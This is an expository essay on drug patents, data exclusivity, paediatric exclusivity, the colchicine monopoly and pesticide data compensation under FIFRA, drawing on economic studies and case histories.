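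Syed then asks why drugs should need stronger protection than other products. In most industries, secrecy and a head start are enough to make innovation pay. Drug regulators raise the cost of innovating by requiring the originator to run expensive trials, and they cut the cost of copying by letting followers rely on the results. Syed thinks this combination, more than anything about chemistry, makes drugs different. If so, a patent directly protects the invention of the drug, which is the cheaper knowledge, and protects the expensive trial results only as a side effect.

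Patents can be a poor substitute for rights over trial results, because an obvious idea can't be patented even if it needs an expensive trial. Merck held a patent on a once-weekly dose of an osteoporosis drug, but a trade newsletter had already suggested both the schedule and the amount, and in 2005 an appeals court held the patent invalid as obvious. Someone still had to establish that the larger weekly dose was safe.

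The mismatch also rewards small changes to existing drugs. Syed counted 2,872 new drug products that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2023, leaving out four years with poor data. Almost 70 percent were new forms, combinations or uses of ingredients already on the market, and the FDA had rated 86 percent of those as offering no significant advance. These ratings are a rough guide, since the agency assigns them when it receives an application rather than after doctors have used the drug.

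The argument is weakest in claiming that companies would discover enough new compounds without patents. The 70 percent figure for the trials' share of spending leaves out the cost of capital, which adds more to discovery because that money is spent first and tied up for longer. Including it lowers the trials' share from 69 percent to 57 percent in the Tufts estimate of $2.6 billion per drug. A head start is also worth less for drugs than in other industries. A software company can start selling as soon as its product works, while a new compound earns nothing until the trials are over.

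### Long trials use up the patent

Suppose a company files its patent two years before trials begin, and the FDA takes a year to review the results. The drug reaches the market with 13 years of its patent left if the trials last four years, but only three if they last 14. American law restores some of the lost time, but never more than five years, so a drug with 14 years of trials gets at most eight years on the market under patent.

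Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for the consequences in cancer research. Cancer trials traditionally compare how long patients survive, so they finish sooner when patients are close to death. For example, one trial followed patients whose prostate cancer had spread for about a year, while another followed patients whose cancer was still confined to the prostate for about nine years.

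The study combined a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival statistics, and compared cancers by type and stage. There were about 9 percent fewer trials where the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher. That alone proves little, because patients with early cancers may have less need of new drugs, or the science may be harder.

Two further comparisons suggest that the length of trials helps explain the shortage. In blood cancers such as leukaemia, regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood counts that stand in for survival. Trials can therefore finish quickly even when patients will live for years, and in these cancers better survival was not associated with fewer trials. The shortage was also greater among company-funded trials than among publicly funded ones. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed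 with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays, a loss worth $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000.

The study cannot separate the effect of the patent clock from that of investors' impatience. This matters because longer exclusivity would give little incentive to a company that ignores income 15 years away. Blood cancers also differ from other cancers in more than their endpoints, and the estimate of lost life assumes that the missing trials would have been about as fruitful as those that took place. Still, the difference between private and public funders is hard to explain by medical need alone.

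### What happens when a patent falls

Gaessler and Wagner (2022), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, studied drugs whose European patents were challenged during development, rather than comparing one disease with another. If a drug loses its patent, data exclusivity is the only protection left.

Anyone may oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant, and a panel of three examiners decides the case. If the panel revokes the patent, the originator's loss depends on how long the drug takes to develop. Suppose the regulator approves the drug eight years after the patent filing. The patent has 12 years left and the company can get a three-year extension, for a total of 15 years. Without the patent, the company still has the ten years of combined protection that European law gives every new drug, so it loses five years. If the drug takes 16 years to develop,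 the patent and extension would have given only nine years of protection, so the company loses nothing. About 45 percent of the projects were in that position.

Comparing drugs that lost their patents with drugs that kept them would mislead, because a company fights harder for a patent on a drug that looks good in early tests. Gaessler and Wagner needed what economists call an instrument, a source of nearly random variation that affects what happens to the patent but has nothing to do with the drug. Their instrument was whether the examiner who granted the patent also sat on the opposition panel. This happens in about two thirds of cases, depending on which colleagues are free, and the company learns who is on the panel too late to change its strategy. When the original examiner takes part, the panel is about 5.5 percentage points less likely to revoke or narrow the patent.

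According to the discussion paper that preceded the article (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019), the sample contains 920 drug candidates in 2,788 projects, where a project is one drug tested against one disease. The panel revoked or narrowed at least one patent in 2,459 of the projects.

| Effect of losing one expected year of exclusivity | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chance of approval, all projects (average 30.5 percent) | −3.5 |
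| Chance of entering the next stage of testing (average 50.7 percent) | −4.7 |
| Chance of approval, patent lost before phase II trials | −4.6 |
| Chance of approval, large companies | −4.8 |
| Chance of approval, small companies | −0.7, not distinguishable from zero |

A drop of 3.5 points means that about one in nine projects that would have succeeded no longer does. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a drop of nearly seven points. Companies reacted quickly, mostly by not starting the next round of trials.

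A large company with dozens of projects can drop one and put the money into another, while a small company may have nothing else to work on. When a large company abandons a drug, the world may get a different one a few years later, so the total number of new drugs could fall by less than the 3.5-point result suggests.

There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. The sample includes only projects that had already started, and Gaessler and Wagner expect companies to respond more strongly when deciding whether to start one. People also tend to challenge the patents on valuable drugs, and companies are reluctant to give up those drugs. The patents were invalidated only in Europe, while the study counted approvals in Europe, the United States and Japan.

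The experiment removes patents, though, rather than changing the length of data exclusivity. A patent also blocks rivals that run their own trials, so a year of patent protection may be worth more than a year of data exclusivity. The study did not measure how much good the abandoned drugs would have done. But it does provide evidence that companies finish more drugs when they expect a longer time without copies, which Goldman and colleagues had to assume in their simulation of a twelve-year term.

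### More patents, about the same wait

A company can also respond to a shrinking patent term by filing more patents. A primary patent covers the active ingredient. Secondary patents cover, for example, a particular crystal form of the ingredient, a slow-release tablet, a dose or a new use. Companies file many of these after the primary patent, so they expire after it. Critics call extending protection this way "evergreening".

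American law encourages originators to accumulate patents and generic makers to challenge them. Originators list their patents in the Orange Book, an FDA register, and a generic maker that wants to sell before they expire must address each one. The first to challenge them can earn 180 days as the only generic on the market. Durvasula and Ouellette tracked the resulting patents on small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 2014. The median drug had one patent in 1990 and seven in 2014, while the number of claims in those patents rose from 15 to 141.

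The time before the first generic hardly changed, staying at about 12 years for the typical drug. Drugs had more patents, but generic makers also challenged patents more often, and on average the two effects cancelled out. Generic makers challenged patents on 22 percent of the drugs approved between 1985 and 1987, and on 55 percent of those approved between 2000 and 2002. The asthma drug montelukast, approved in 1998, had a single patent, and a generic arrived on the day it expired, after about 14 years. Pirfenidone, a drug for scarring of the lungs approved in 2014, had 20 patents that should have protected it for nearly 19 years, but a generic went on sale after eight.

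Durvasula and Ouellette found little sign that the additional patents reflected better drugs. Drugs with more patents did not get higher ratings from the French health authority, which grades new medicines by how much they improve on older ones. They won more approvals for new tablets, capsules and strengths, but not significantly more for new diseases or groups of patients. Each additional patent was associated with about 4 percent more trials after approval, although it is unclear which led to which. Companies let nearly half of the listed patents lapse early, even though keeping one in force for its full term costs a large company less than $15,000 in fees.

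Companies also don't seem to use secondary patents to make up for slow trials. Drugs that took longer to develop did not have significantly more patents, so the distortion that Budish and colleagues found probably remains. The two sides spend $2 billion to $4 billion a year on patent litigation.

Individual drugs varied widely around these averages. Sixty had more than 20 years without a generic, and 121 had fewer than seven. The study leaves out biologics, for which public patent records are poorer. It also treats a drug's exclusivity as over once the FDA approves a generic, even if that generic is not yet on sale. Apixaban, for example, has approved generics that are still waiting to go on sale. If such delays have become more common, exclusivity has grown in a way the study would not measure.

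Evergreening can also work without blocking any generic. Shortly before a drug loses protection, its maker may launch a slightly different version with newer patents and persuade doctors to switch their patients to it. Generics of the old version then enter the market on schedule but sell little. A study that follows each new molecule until its first generic will not record this as a delay, even though patients go on paying the higher price.

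### Replacing the patent

Syed would phase out drug patents and rely on a revised regulatory exclusivity. Its strength would depend on what the clinical evidence cost, how risky it was to produce and how much it was worth to patients. Companies would still have a strong incentive to test important new treatments, but a much weaker one to test minor variations. Syed leaves the right's exact length and breadth to later work. Until patents are gone, Syed would stop patents listed in the Orange Book from delaying generics, and would ban settlements in which an originator pays a generic maker to stay out of the market.

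Durvasula and Ouellette want a similar right but would make it voluntary. The FDA would approve no generics for a fixed period, and in return the company would give up its patent rights against generic makers and help them to enter when the period ends. They suggest 12 years as a starting point for discussion, which is roughly what drugs get now and what American biologics already have. The company might also have to publish evidence of how much its drug improves on existing treatments.

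They use a simple model to show why the length of exclusivity matters. If a drug succeeds with probability p and then earns a profit of π a year during t years of exclusivity, a company that pays c to develop it breaks even when p × t × π = c. The company so needs at least c / (p × π) years of exclusivity. They apply the model to four imaginary drugs, each with a 10 percent chance of success and a useful life of 20 years.

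| Drug | Development cost | Yearly profit under exclusivity | Yearly value to patients | Exclusivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 million | $800 million | $8.5 billion | 3.75 years |
| B | $600 million | $500 million | $3.6 billion | 12 years |
| C | $200 million | $750 million | $500 million | 2.7 years |
| D | $400 million | $800 million | $200 million | 5 years |

Drug D is profitable but not worth having, because even if every patient could get it from the first day, its expected value over 20 years would only equal its cost. A rule that excludes drugs with very small benefits would keep it out. Of the other three drugs, a five-year term brings only A and C to market. A fifteen-year term adds B, which is worth about $5.0 billion after its costs, but high prices then keep some patients from A and C for ten more years, a loss of $2.7 billion. A twelve-year term is better still,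 because it is long enough to bring B to market, raises B's net value to about $5.3 billion and cuts the loss on A and C to $1.9 billion.

The model ignores interest, which would lengthen the terms companies need. A real regulator also would not know the model's numbers, which is a serious difficulty for Syed's version because the regulator has to adjust the reward to the evidence. An agency that could work out the right term for each drug would know enough to pay for the drug directly and let everyone copy it immediately. With a few broad categories, like those in Europe's new law, the regulator would need to know less, but the terms would fit each drug less well.

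A complete ban on drug patents would also conflict with the international TRIPS agreement, which requires most countries to offer 20-year patents in all fields of technology. Canada lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2000 merely for letting generic makers stockpile their products during the last six months of a patent. In the United States, companies could argue that the government was taking their property without compensation. The voluntary version avoids both problems.

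Patents also do some things before approval that exclusivity does not. A university or small company that discovers a compound can patent it and sell the rights to a larger firm that can afford the trials. If the only reward goes to whoever completes the trials, the discoverer has less to sell. Without patents, several companies might also run the same trials in a race for approval. This objection is hard to dismiss given Syed's own account of why trials need coordination. Exclusivity that began only at approval would not prevent such a race, so the right would have to include some way of reserving a compound before its trials begin.

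Durvasula and Ouellette also worry that governments would find it easier to go back on a promise of data exclusivity than on patents. Once a drug exists, high prices only do harm, and voters will want them cut. Patents may be a more credible commitment because they are older and courts are used to protecting them. This objection seems weaker, since the EU's 2026 reform, for example, exempts every medicine submitted for approval before the new rules apply.

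The voluntary version has a different weakness. A bill that Congress considered in 2014 offered 15 years of exclusivity to companies that gave up their patents. The legal scholar Scott Hemphill argued at the time that only companies expecting less than 15 years from their patents would accept, so the term would be "a floor, not a ceiling". Average exclusivity would rise, and companies with the strongest collections of patents would keep them.

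Durvasula and Ouellette would therefore penalise companies that kept their patents by taking away the existing exclusivities, including the five-year term for new ingredients. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, could also favour drugs in the new system, or negotiate the prices of other drugs much earlier. Federal health programmes account for more than 40 percent of American spending on prescription drugs, so few companies could ignore them. If Congress passed the new exclusivity without those penalties, drugs with weak patents would gain years of protection, while companies with stronger patents would keep them and lose nothing.

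## Extra exclusivity for testing medicines already on sale

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to keep testing it. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, for patients or conditions the company never studied. A further trial may therefore add few sales, while a bad result could reduce sales substantially. This lack of testing hurt children most. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007) point out in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* that historically only about a quarter of the drugs on the US market had enough data on children to support instructions on dosing, safety or effectiveness. Doctors relied on what they knew about adults, although children often absorb drugs differently and can have different side effects.

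In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to produce more data on the use of their medicines in children, but few did. In 1997 Congress offered extra exclusivity to companies that produced such data. In 2009 a company also won exclusivity for testing colchicine, a gout remedy so old that the FDA had never approved it. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs, and buyers funded new evidence about how to use them through higher prices.

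### Six months for studies in children

Paediatric exclusivity starts with a written request from the FDA. If the agency thinks that data on children could benefit their health, it asks the company for specific studies by a deadline. Under the U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs*, the company has 180 days to accept or decline. If it completes the studies on time and submits the reports, the FDA then has 180 days to accept or reject them.

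The FDA may consider only whether the studies fairly respond to its request, whether they followed accepted scientific principles and whether the company reported them properly. A company can therefore earn the full reward by showing that its drug does not help children. If the reward required a positive result, companies would avoid the studies most likely to produce a negative one, and doctors may need those studies most. But a company earns no extra reward for making a study more informative than the FDA asked for, so the quality of the evidence depends heavily on how well the agency writes its request.

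The reward is six months added to whatever protection the drug still has, so a drug whose protection has expired gets no extension. Five years of data exclusivity become five and a half, and when a patent expires, the FDA waits another six months before approving generics. The extension covers the whole drug, including sales to adults, who are the main buyers of most medicines.

Between 2002 and 2005, the FDA issued 214 requests for pediatric studies of drugs still under patent, and companies agreed to 173, according to *Pediatric Drug Research* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. By the end of 2005, the FDA had granted 52 extensions of exclusivity and refused three.

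### What the studies found

In the first 15 years, from 1998 to 2012, the FDA issued 401 requests and rewarded the makers of 189 drugs, according to U.S. Pharmacist. Of those drugs, 173 gained new information about children on their labels, and 108 gained approval for a new or wider use in children. For 78 drugs, the trials did not establish that the drug worked in children.

Some of the unfavourable findings were important. In one study, critically ill children sedated with the anaesthetic propofol died more often than those given standard sedatives. Eight trials of an antidepressant in Li and colleagues' sample failed to show that it worked in children. The FDA's advisers later recommended a warning that certain antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thinking and behaviour in young patients. Most of the data behind that warning came from studies that companies had run to earn the six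 months.

Li and colleagues also looked at all 59 drugs whose makers submitted studies from 2002 to 2004. The labels of 20 drugs changed, some in more than one way: five gave new doses, nine added safety information and twelve now said the drug was not effective in children. They concluded that 34 percent of the time, doctors prescribing these drugs before 2002 had been making a dosing error or exposing a child to risk for little benefit. That does not follow, because 34 percent is the share of drugs whose labels changed, and those drugs may account for much more or less than 34 percent of prescriptions.

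Doctors did not always hear about the results. Benjamin and colleagues (2006) followed 253 studies that companies had completed for the programme between 1998 and 2004, and FDAnews reports that journals had published only 113 of them. Duke Health's *Study Finds Safety Test Results on Children's Drugs Not Always Reaching Physicians* reports that journals published 54 percent of the studies that led to a favourable label change, but 36 percent of those that led to an unfavourable one. Turner and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction for antidepressant trials in adults. Companies received their six months of exclusivity for reporting to the FDA, and publishing the study would not have extended it.

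Congress dealt with this in 2007 by adding separate duties. The FDA must now require the label to describe each study's results, including negative and inconclusive ones, and must publish its reviewers' assessments within 210 days of receiving the report. If a company refuses to change its label, the FDA can declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

### What the six months were worth

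Li and colleagues chose nine of the 59 drugs, one from each of nine areas of medicine. They estimated the cost of the 27 trials from the final reports, using databases of prices in earlier trial contracts, and companies confirmed the estimates on condition of anonymity. The median cost of fulfilling a written request was $12.3 million, and costs ranged from $5.1 million to $43.8 million. After tax, the median company gained $134 million more from the extension than it had spent on the trials.

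The results for six of the nine show how widely the returns varied.

| Drug tested in children for | US sales per year | Cost of trials after tax | Net gain from 6 months | Net gain if 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $3,985 million | $6.9 million | $507.9 million | $250.5 million |
| Depression and anxiety | $2,738 million | $34.7 million | $242.4 million | $103.8 million |
| Tumours | $775 million | $3.7 million | $119.1 million | $57.7 million |
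| Attention deficit disorder | $751 million | $30.1 million | $69.6 million | $19.7 million |
| High blood pressure | $292 million | $10.4 million | $40.9 million | $15.3 million |
| Bacterial infection | $45 million | $13.2 million | −$8.9 million | −$11.1 million |

The antibiotic's trials cost almost twice as much as the reflux drug's, but the antibiotic's maker lost money, while the reflux drug's maker earned more than 70 times what it had spent.

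The sample makes the programme look more generous than it was at the time. Five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of the full 59, whose median sales were $181 million. Li and colleagues' assumptions give a rough idea of what the extension was worth for a drug of that size. They assumed that discounts take 10 percent of listed sales, that half of the rest goes on making and marketing the drug, and that tax takes 30 percent of the profit. Half a year of exclusivity is then worth

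0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.1575,

or about 16 percent of a year's sales. For the median drug that comes to $28.5 million, or about $22.6 million if the extension is three years away and the company discounts at 8 percent a year. After paying for trials at the sample's median after-tax cost of $10.4 million, the company is about $12 million ahead, less than a tenth of the median gain in the sample.

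Even that is probably too high, because the calculation counts all sales during the six months as a gain, and an originator keeps some of its customers after generics arrive. In *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024) assumed that generics take 55 percent of the market in their first six months. On that assumption, the $22.6 million shrinks to about $12.4 million and the company barely breaks even. Li and colleagues thought that several of the 59 drugs had come close to breaking even.

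A later and much larger sample suggests that companies usually profited. *Labeling changes and costs for clinical trials* (Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2018) covered 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012, after 141 trials with 20,240 children. The trials for each drug cost a median of $36.4 million, and the middle half ranged from $16.6 million to $100.6 million. These figures are higher than Li and colleagues' partly because they include a charge of 10 percent a year for the money tied up. For the 48 drugs with sales data, the median net return was $176 million, and the middle half ranged from $47 million to $404 million. The median ratio of net return to trial cost was 6.8, but for a quarter of the drugs it was less than 0.8.

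In return, 29 drugs gained a wider age range for an existing use, three gained a new use and 16 gained new safety information. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits* (Brennan, 2018) reports that 31 of the 54 drugs proved safe and effective for children in at least one study.

Sarpatwari and colleagues found equally uneven rewards for four cancer drugs. On average, the trials cost $39 million per drug and the extension brought in $309 million in revenue. The extension brought in $741 million for ruxolitinib, a drug for blood disorders, after two trials, but only $42 million for eribulin, which treats breast cancer, after three. Of the four drugs, only dasatinib gained an approved use in children. The Children's Oncology Group, a nonprofit network that the US National Cancer Institute supports, ran nine of the twelve trials. Manufacturers paid the network for this work,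 but they could use it only because public money had helped to build it.

### Why adult sales are a poor measure

The reward for studying a drug in children has almost nothing to do with what the study costs. The cost depends on how many children the study needs, how long it lasts and what doctors have to measure, while the reward depends on the drug's total sales just before generics arrive.

Love, Ress and Cassedy (2023), in *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost*, a note for the advocacy group KEI, compare the number of children the FDA asked companies to study with government spending on the same drugs. For mirabegron, a bladder drug, the FDA asked for at least 50 children, and Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, spent about $2 billion on the drug in 2021. For fidaxomicin, an antibiotic for a gut infection, the FDA asked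 for at least 135 children, and the two programmes spent $79 million. If other buyers spend in similar proportions, six more months of exclusivity would bring in about 26 times as much for mirabegron as for fidaxomicin, for a study with little more than a third as many children.

The extension cannot reward companies for studying drugs that have already lost their protection, though children who take these drugs need the evidence just as much. By 2005 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had identified 40 such drugs that needed testing in children. GAO reports that the FDA asked companies to study 16 of them, and one company accepted. By the end of that year, NIH had funded studies of seven of the other 15.

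Congress has considered cutting the extension to three months, which would still have left eight of Li and colleagues' nine drugs profitable. However, the typical drug among the 59, with $181 million in sales, would barely have covered the cost of its trials, even if generics would otherwise have taken all its sales. The reflux drug's maker would have collected $250 million for trials that cost it $7 million. A shorter extension for all drugs saves money by giving up studies of those with modest sales, and it still overpays for studies of the best sellers.

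One argument for linking the reward to sales in some way is that a study can reduce a drug's sales as well as increase them. Suppose a drug sells $1 billion a year and has three years of protection left, and a study in children has one chance in 20 of revealing a harm that cuts its total sales by a fifth. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $3 billion, or $30 million. The company would not run this study for a payment that covered only the cost of the trials, and the payment it needs rises with the drug's sales. But six months of extra exclusivity preserves up to $500 million in sales, far more than is needed to offset this risk. A cap would keep some link to sales while preventing rewards of hundreds of millions of dollars for a small study.

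Sinha and colleagues suggest replacing the extension with a fixed award that the company could claim after completing each requested study. The regulator would need to estimate what a study costs, which is much easier than estimating what a drug is worth. Li and colleagues estimated study costs by combining trial reports with industry price data. Love and colleagues want the FDA to estimate what a study would cost and what the extension would cost the public before it sends a request. If the extension would cost far more than the study, the government should consider paying for the study directly.

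Either change would need money from Congress every year, while an extension never appears in the budget. This is probably the main reason the extension has lasted. The public still pays, but the cost is spread among insurers, patients and state programmes. The review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines* cites an estimate that the extension cost Medicaid in Utah, a small state, $2.2 million for three classes of drugs. Much of this money is a transfer from buyers to the company, so not all of it is a loss to society. NIH's record with older drugs suggests that direct funding may fall short when it competes with other spending.

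The extension gives companies little reason to hurry. It starts when the drug's other protection ends, no matter when the company tested the drug in children, and a later study costs less in present value. The FDA awarded exclusivity for the four cancer drugs between 11 and 13 years after first approving them. For most of that time, doctors treated children with cancer without the results. In 2017, according to notes to the U.S. Code, Congress told the FDA to draw up a plan for getting these studies earlier but left the reward unchanged.

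### Paying for studies that the law already requires

The FDA can also order companies to test drugs in children. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, the agency first tried this with a rule in 1998, a federal court struck the rule down in 2002, and Congress gave the FDA the power by law soon afterward. When Congress renewed the exclusivity reward in 2007, it considered, among other questions, why the government should reward companies for studies it could require.

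The requirement has led to more label changes than the reward has. Between 2002 and 2019, 768 products gained new labelling for children, according to the review *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* (2026). The requirement alone accounted for 63 percent, the reward alone for 21 percent, and the two together for 16 percent. But the requirement mostly covers the condition for which a company seeks approval in adults, while a written request can cover other uses too. This matters for diseases that differ between adults and children, such as many cancers.

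Required studies are also slow. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (2025) examined new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of 117 drugs with required studies due by the end of 2024, 64 had gained information on children by then, after an average of 5.6 years. The average was 8.3 years when the new information was that the drug had not proved safe and effective in children.

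The reward led to new labels for 173 drugs, or 43 percent of the 401 written requests, compared with 55 percent for the requirement. Some of the requested studies were still under way in 2012, so the true difference may be small or even reversed. The 92 percent figure for rewarded drugs is not comparable, because it leaves out companies that declined or never finished, whereas the requirement's 117 drugs include those whose studies were late. On these numbers, the reward is no more reliable than the requirement, and it costs far more.

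The law also allows a written request to consist of studies that the company already has to carry out. Six months of exclusivity may then speed up those studies or ensure that the company finishes them, but the public pays for work that the law already required.

Defenders of the reward point to its benefits for children. *Measuring the Patient Health, Societal and Economic Benefits of US Pediatric Therapeutics* puts the gross economic benefit of the research that the extension encouraged at about $360 billion. This figure does not subtract what buyers paid, and it depends heavily on the value placed on better health and further research. Still, knowing the right dose for millions of children is very valuable, and the studies may well have been worth more than the extension cost. But that does not justify paying $741 million for evidence that companies have produced elsewhere for a tenth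 as much.

### Colchicine

Doctors have prescribed colchicine for gout since the 19th century (Bibbins-Domingo 2014, *In case you missed it…. Why we fill out prior authorization forms*). The drug was on the market before the FDA had the power to approve medicines, so several companies sold it without approval, for about 9 cents a pill.

In 2006 the FDA began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which aimed to bring drugs sold without approval up to modern standards or remove them from sale. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs* notes that, as a result, the first manufacturer to win approval for an old drug could become its only seller. NEJM Clinician explains that URL Pharma, a Philadelphia company, responded by studying colchicine in order to sell it under a brand name.

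Its main trial compared two doses of colchicine for treating a gout attack. Doctors had traditionally told patients to keep taking the drug every hour or so until the pain eased or they developed diarrhoea. The trial randomly assigned patients to a high dose resembling this practice, a much lower dose or a placebo, and 184 of them had an attack and took the treatment.

| Treatment | Patients whose pain fell by at least half within 24 hours | Patients with diarrhoea |
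|---|---|---|
| High dose, 4.8 mg over six hours | 33% | 77% |
| Low dose, 1.8 mg over one hour | 38% | 23% |
| Placebo | 16% | 14% |

The low dose relieved pain about as well as the high dose and caused far less diarrhoea. URL also gave healthy volunteers colchicine together with other medicines. Clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, more than tripled the amount of colchicine in their blood. The FDA knew of 117 patients who had died while taking ordinary doses of colchicine, and this result helped to explain why about half of them had also been taking clarithromycin.

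The FDA approved URL's version, Colcrys, in July 2009. It granted three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease that causes repeated bouts of fever and pain. URL had run no new trial of whether colchicine worked for that disease, relying instead on published studies other researchers had done decades earlier. The company therefore got longer exclusivity for the use on which it had produced less evidence.

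Exclusivity stops the FDA from approving copies, but the old pills had never had approval, so exclusivity alone could not have removed them from the market. URL sued their makers, the FDA ordered unapproved versions off the market, and by early 2011 URL had the market to itself, according to Harvard Medical School. Kesselheim and Solomon (2010), quoted in *How the government bent the cost curve in the wrong direction*, reported that URL had raised the price from $0.09 to $4.85 a pill, and estimated that this could add as much as $50 million a year to the budgets of insurance programmes.

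The increase hardly mattered to someone with one gout attack a year, because the low dose takes three pills and its cost rose from 27 cents to about $15. But many gout patients take colchicine every day to prevent attacks, and people with familial Mediterranean fever take it for life. At two pills a day, the cost of a year's supply rose from $66 to about $3,540. Most of the money therefore came from patients taking the drug in ways that URL's trial had not tested.

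Some patients with familial Mediterranean fever (FMF) responded differently to different brands of colchicine. *Colchicine brand switching in FMF patients* (Jagger and McGonagle, 2013) describes a resulting "therapeutic crisis" after five unapproved brands had to leave the market. In 2014, Bibbins-Domingo, a doctor in San Francisco, was still filling out forms to persuade insurers to pay for the drug.

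The three-year exclusivity ended in 2012, but URL had also patented the lower dose and a way of adjusting the dose for patients who took interacting drugs. The small trial that earned the exclusivity had also produced something to patent, which led to a longer monopoly. Cheaper versions did not arrive until 2015, and they still cost far more than the old pills.

Defenders of the exclusivity can point to gains. No earlier trial had compared the two doses, and the result spared patients a miserable side effect. Doctors received precise instructions for reducing the dose when a patient takes an interacting drug, which can prevent deaths. Approval also meant the FDA had checked how the pills were made. None of the earlier manufacturers had done this work, although they had sold colchicine for decades. They had little reason to do it when several of them were selling the drug at 9 cents a pill.

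Some of this was already known. European guidelines recommended low doses in 2006, and doctors had published reports of dangerous interactions for years. The FDA could have used its own records of deaths to warn about clarithromycin without granting anyone exclusivity. The warnings also seem to have had little effect on prescribing. A 2015 study of commercially insured patients by Kesselheim and colleagues found that after the exclusivity took effect, doctors started fewer people on colchicine and patients' costs rose, but prescriptions of colchicine alongside the drugs that make it dangerous did not clearly fall.

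The price was also out of proportion to the work. Sales of Colcrys exceeded $430 million in 2011, and the Japanese company Takeda bought URL the following year for $800 million. The median efficacy trial in Li and colleagues' study had a similar number of patients and cost $6.5 million. Even if URL spent $100 million on all its studies and the application, Colcrys brought in that much in about three months. A later study of public spending found that the high cost lasted for years. In an editorial about that study, quoted by RheumNow, the pharmacist Joseph Guglielmo wrote that the company had invested only a fraction of what a new drug costs, and that Colcrys had "provided no increased value". The second claim goes too far because the dose comparison was valuable, but public funders could have bought that comparison for a tiny fraction of what buyers paid for Colcrys.

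Exclusivity for a new drug delays cheap copies, but for colchicine it took away cheap pills that patients were already using. The evidence therefore had to be valuable enough to make up for fewer people taking the drug, and the Unapproved Drugs Initiative included no step to check this. The FDA chooses the research question when it asks a company to study a drug in children, but it did not do so here, and it did not compare the likely benefit of the evidence with the cost of a monopoly.

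The most important recent evidence on colchicine did not depend on this exclusivity. Works in Progress describes two trials, COLCOT and LoDoCo2, which tested the drug in thousands of patients. A daily dose of half a milligram reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 23 percent in patients who had recently had a heart attack and by around 30 percent in those with stable heart disease. Governments and charities outside the United States provided much of the money, and the drug remained cheap in most of the countries where the trials took place.

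## Pesticides: rivals may use the data if they pay

URL Pharma's competitors disappeared as its reward for testing colchicine. American pesticide law can also reward a company for testing by making competitors pay to use its data. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register a pesticide before a company may sell it, and the EPA asks for tests of the product's effects on people, wildlife and the environment. The originator of a new active ingredient gets ten years of data exclusivity. For some years afterward, a competitor may rely on the tests without the originator's permission if it has offered to pay for them.

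This is data compensation, which left both firms better off in the two-firm example once they had found the right price. Congress, EPA and the pesticide industry have had great trouble finding the right price for pesticide data.

### The 1978 compromise

Congress first tried data compensation in 1972, when it let EPA use one company's tests to assess another's product if the second company offered "reasonable compensation". If the two disagreed on the amount, EPA was to set it. But EPA could not use trade secrets under this rule. Originators argued that their safety tests were trade secrets, and several courts agreed. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985).

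EPA also failed to work out how to set the price. A consultant it hired advised against trying to write a formula. EPA then proposed a few factors to consider, but withdrew them after many complaints. "We frankly don't know how to do it," the head of its pesticide office told Congress in 1977.

The trade association of the large chemical companies wanted twelve years of exclusivity and no compulsory sharing. The smaller companies, which mostly mix and sell ingredients that others invented, wanted sharing at a price based on the cost of the tests. According to *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (1986), a law review note, the two groups eventually agreed to back ten years of exclusivity, and the large companies agreed to share the cost of further tests that EPA demanded on older products. EPA and the Justice Department opposed the exclusivity because it would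 keep competitors out.

The law Congress passed in 1978 gives exclusivity only to data on new active ingredients, requires payment for most other recent data, and leaves the price to private arbitrators. Senator Patrick Leahy, who helped draft it, argued that ten years of exclusivity would do little extra harm to competition because most new ingredients would have patents that lasted longer.

### When the ten and fifteen years start

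According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, the ten years of exclusivity run from the pesticide's first registration, while the fifteen years of compensation run from the day the company submitted the particular study. If a company submits its tests in January 2010 and EPA first registers the pesticide in January 2012, exclusivity lasts until January 2022 and the compensation period ends in January 2025.

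| Study | Submitted | Exclusivity ends | Duty to offer payment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | January 2010 | January 2022 | January 2025 |
| Tests for a new use | January 2018 | January 2022 | January 2033 |
| Further safety test demanded by EPA | January 2024 | None | January 2039 |

In this example, followers pay for the original tests for three years after the ten years of exclusivity, rather than the five years people often describe, because EPA took two years to review the tests. A follower that arrives in 2026 can use the original tests for free but still has to pay for the tests of the new use.

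The further safety test in the last row gets no exclusivity. By the time EPA requires it, several companies may be selling the same old pesticide. EPA can demand the test from all of them, and they can run it together or split the cost. If Congress had offered exclusivity to whoever ran the test, one company could have pushed the others off the market, as URL did with colchicine. EPA does not need to offer exclusivity to get the test done, because companies that fail to supply the data can lose their registrations.

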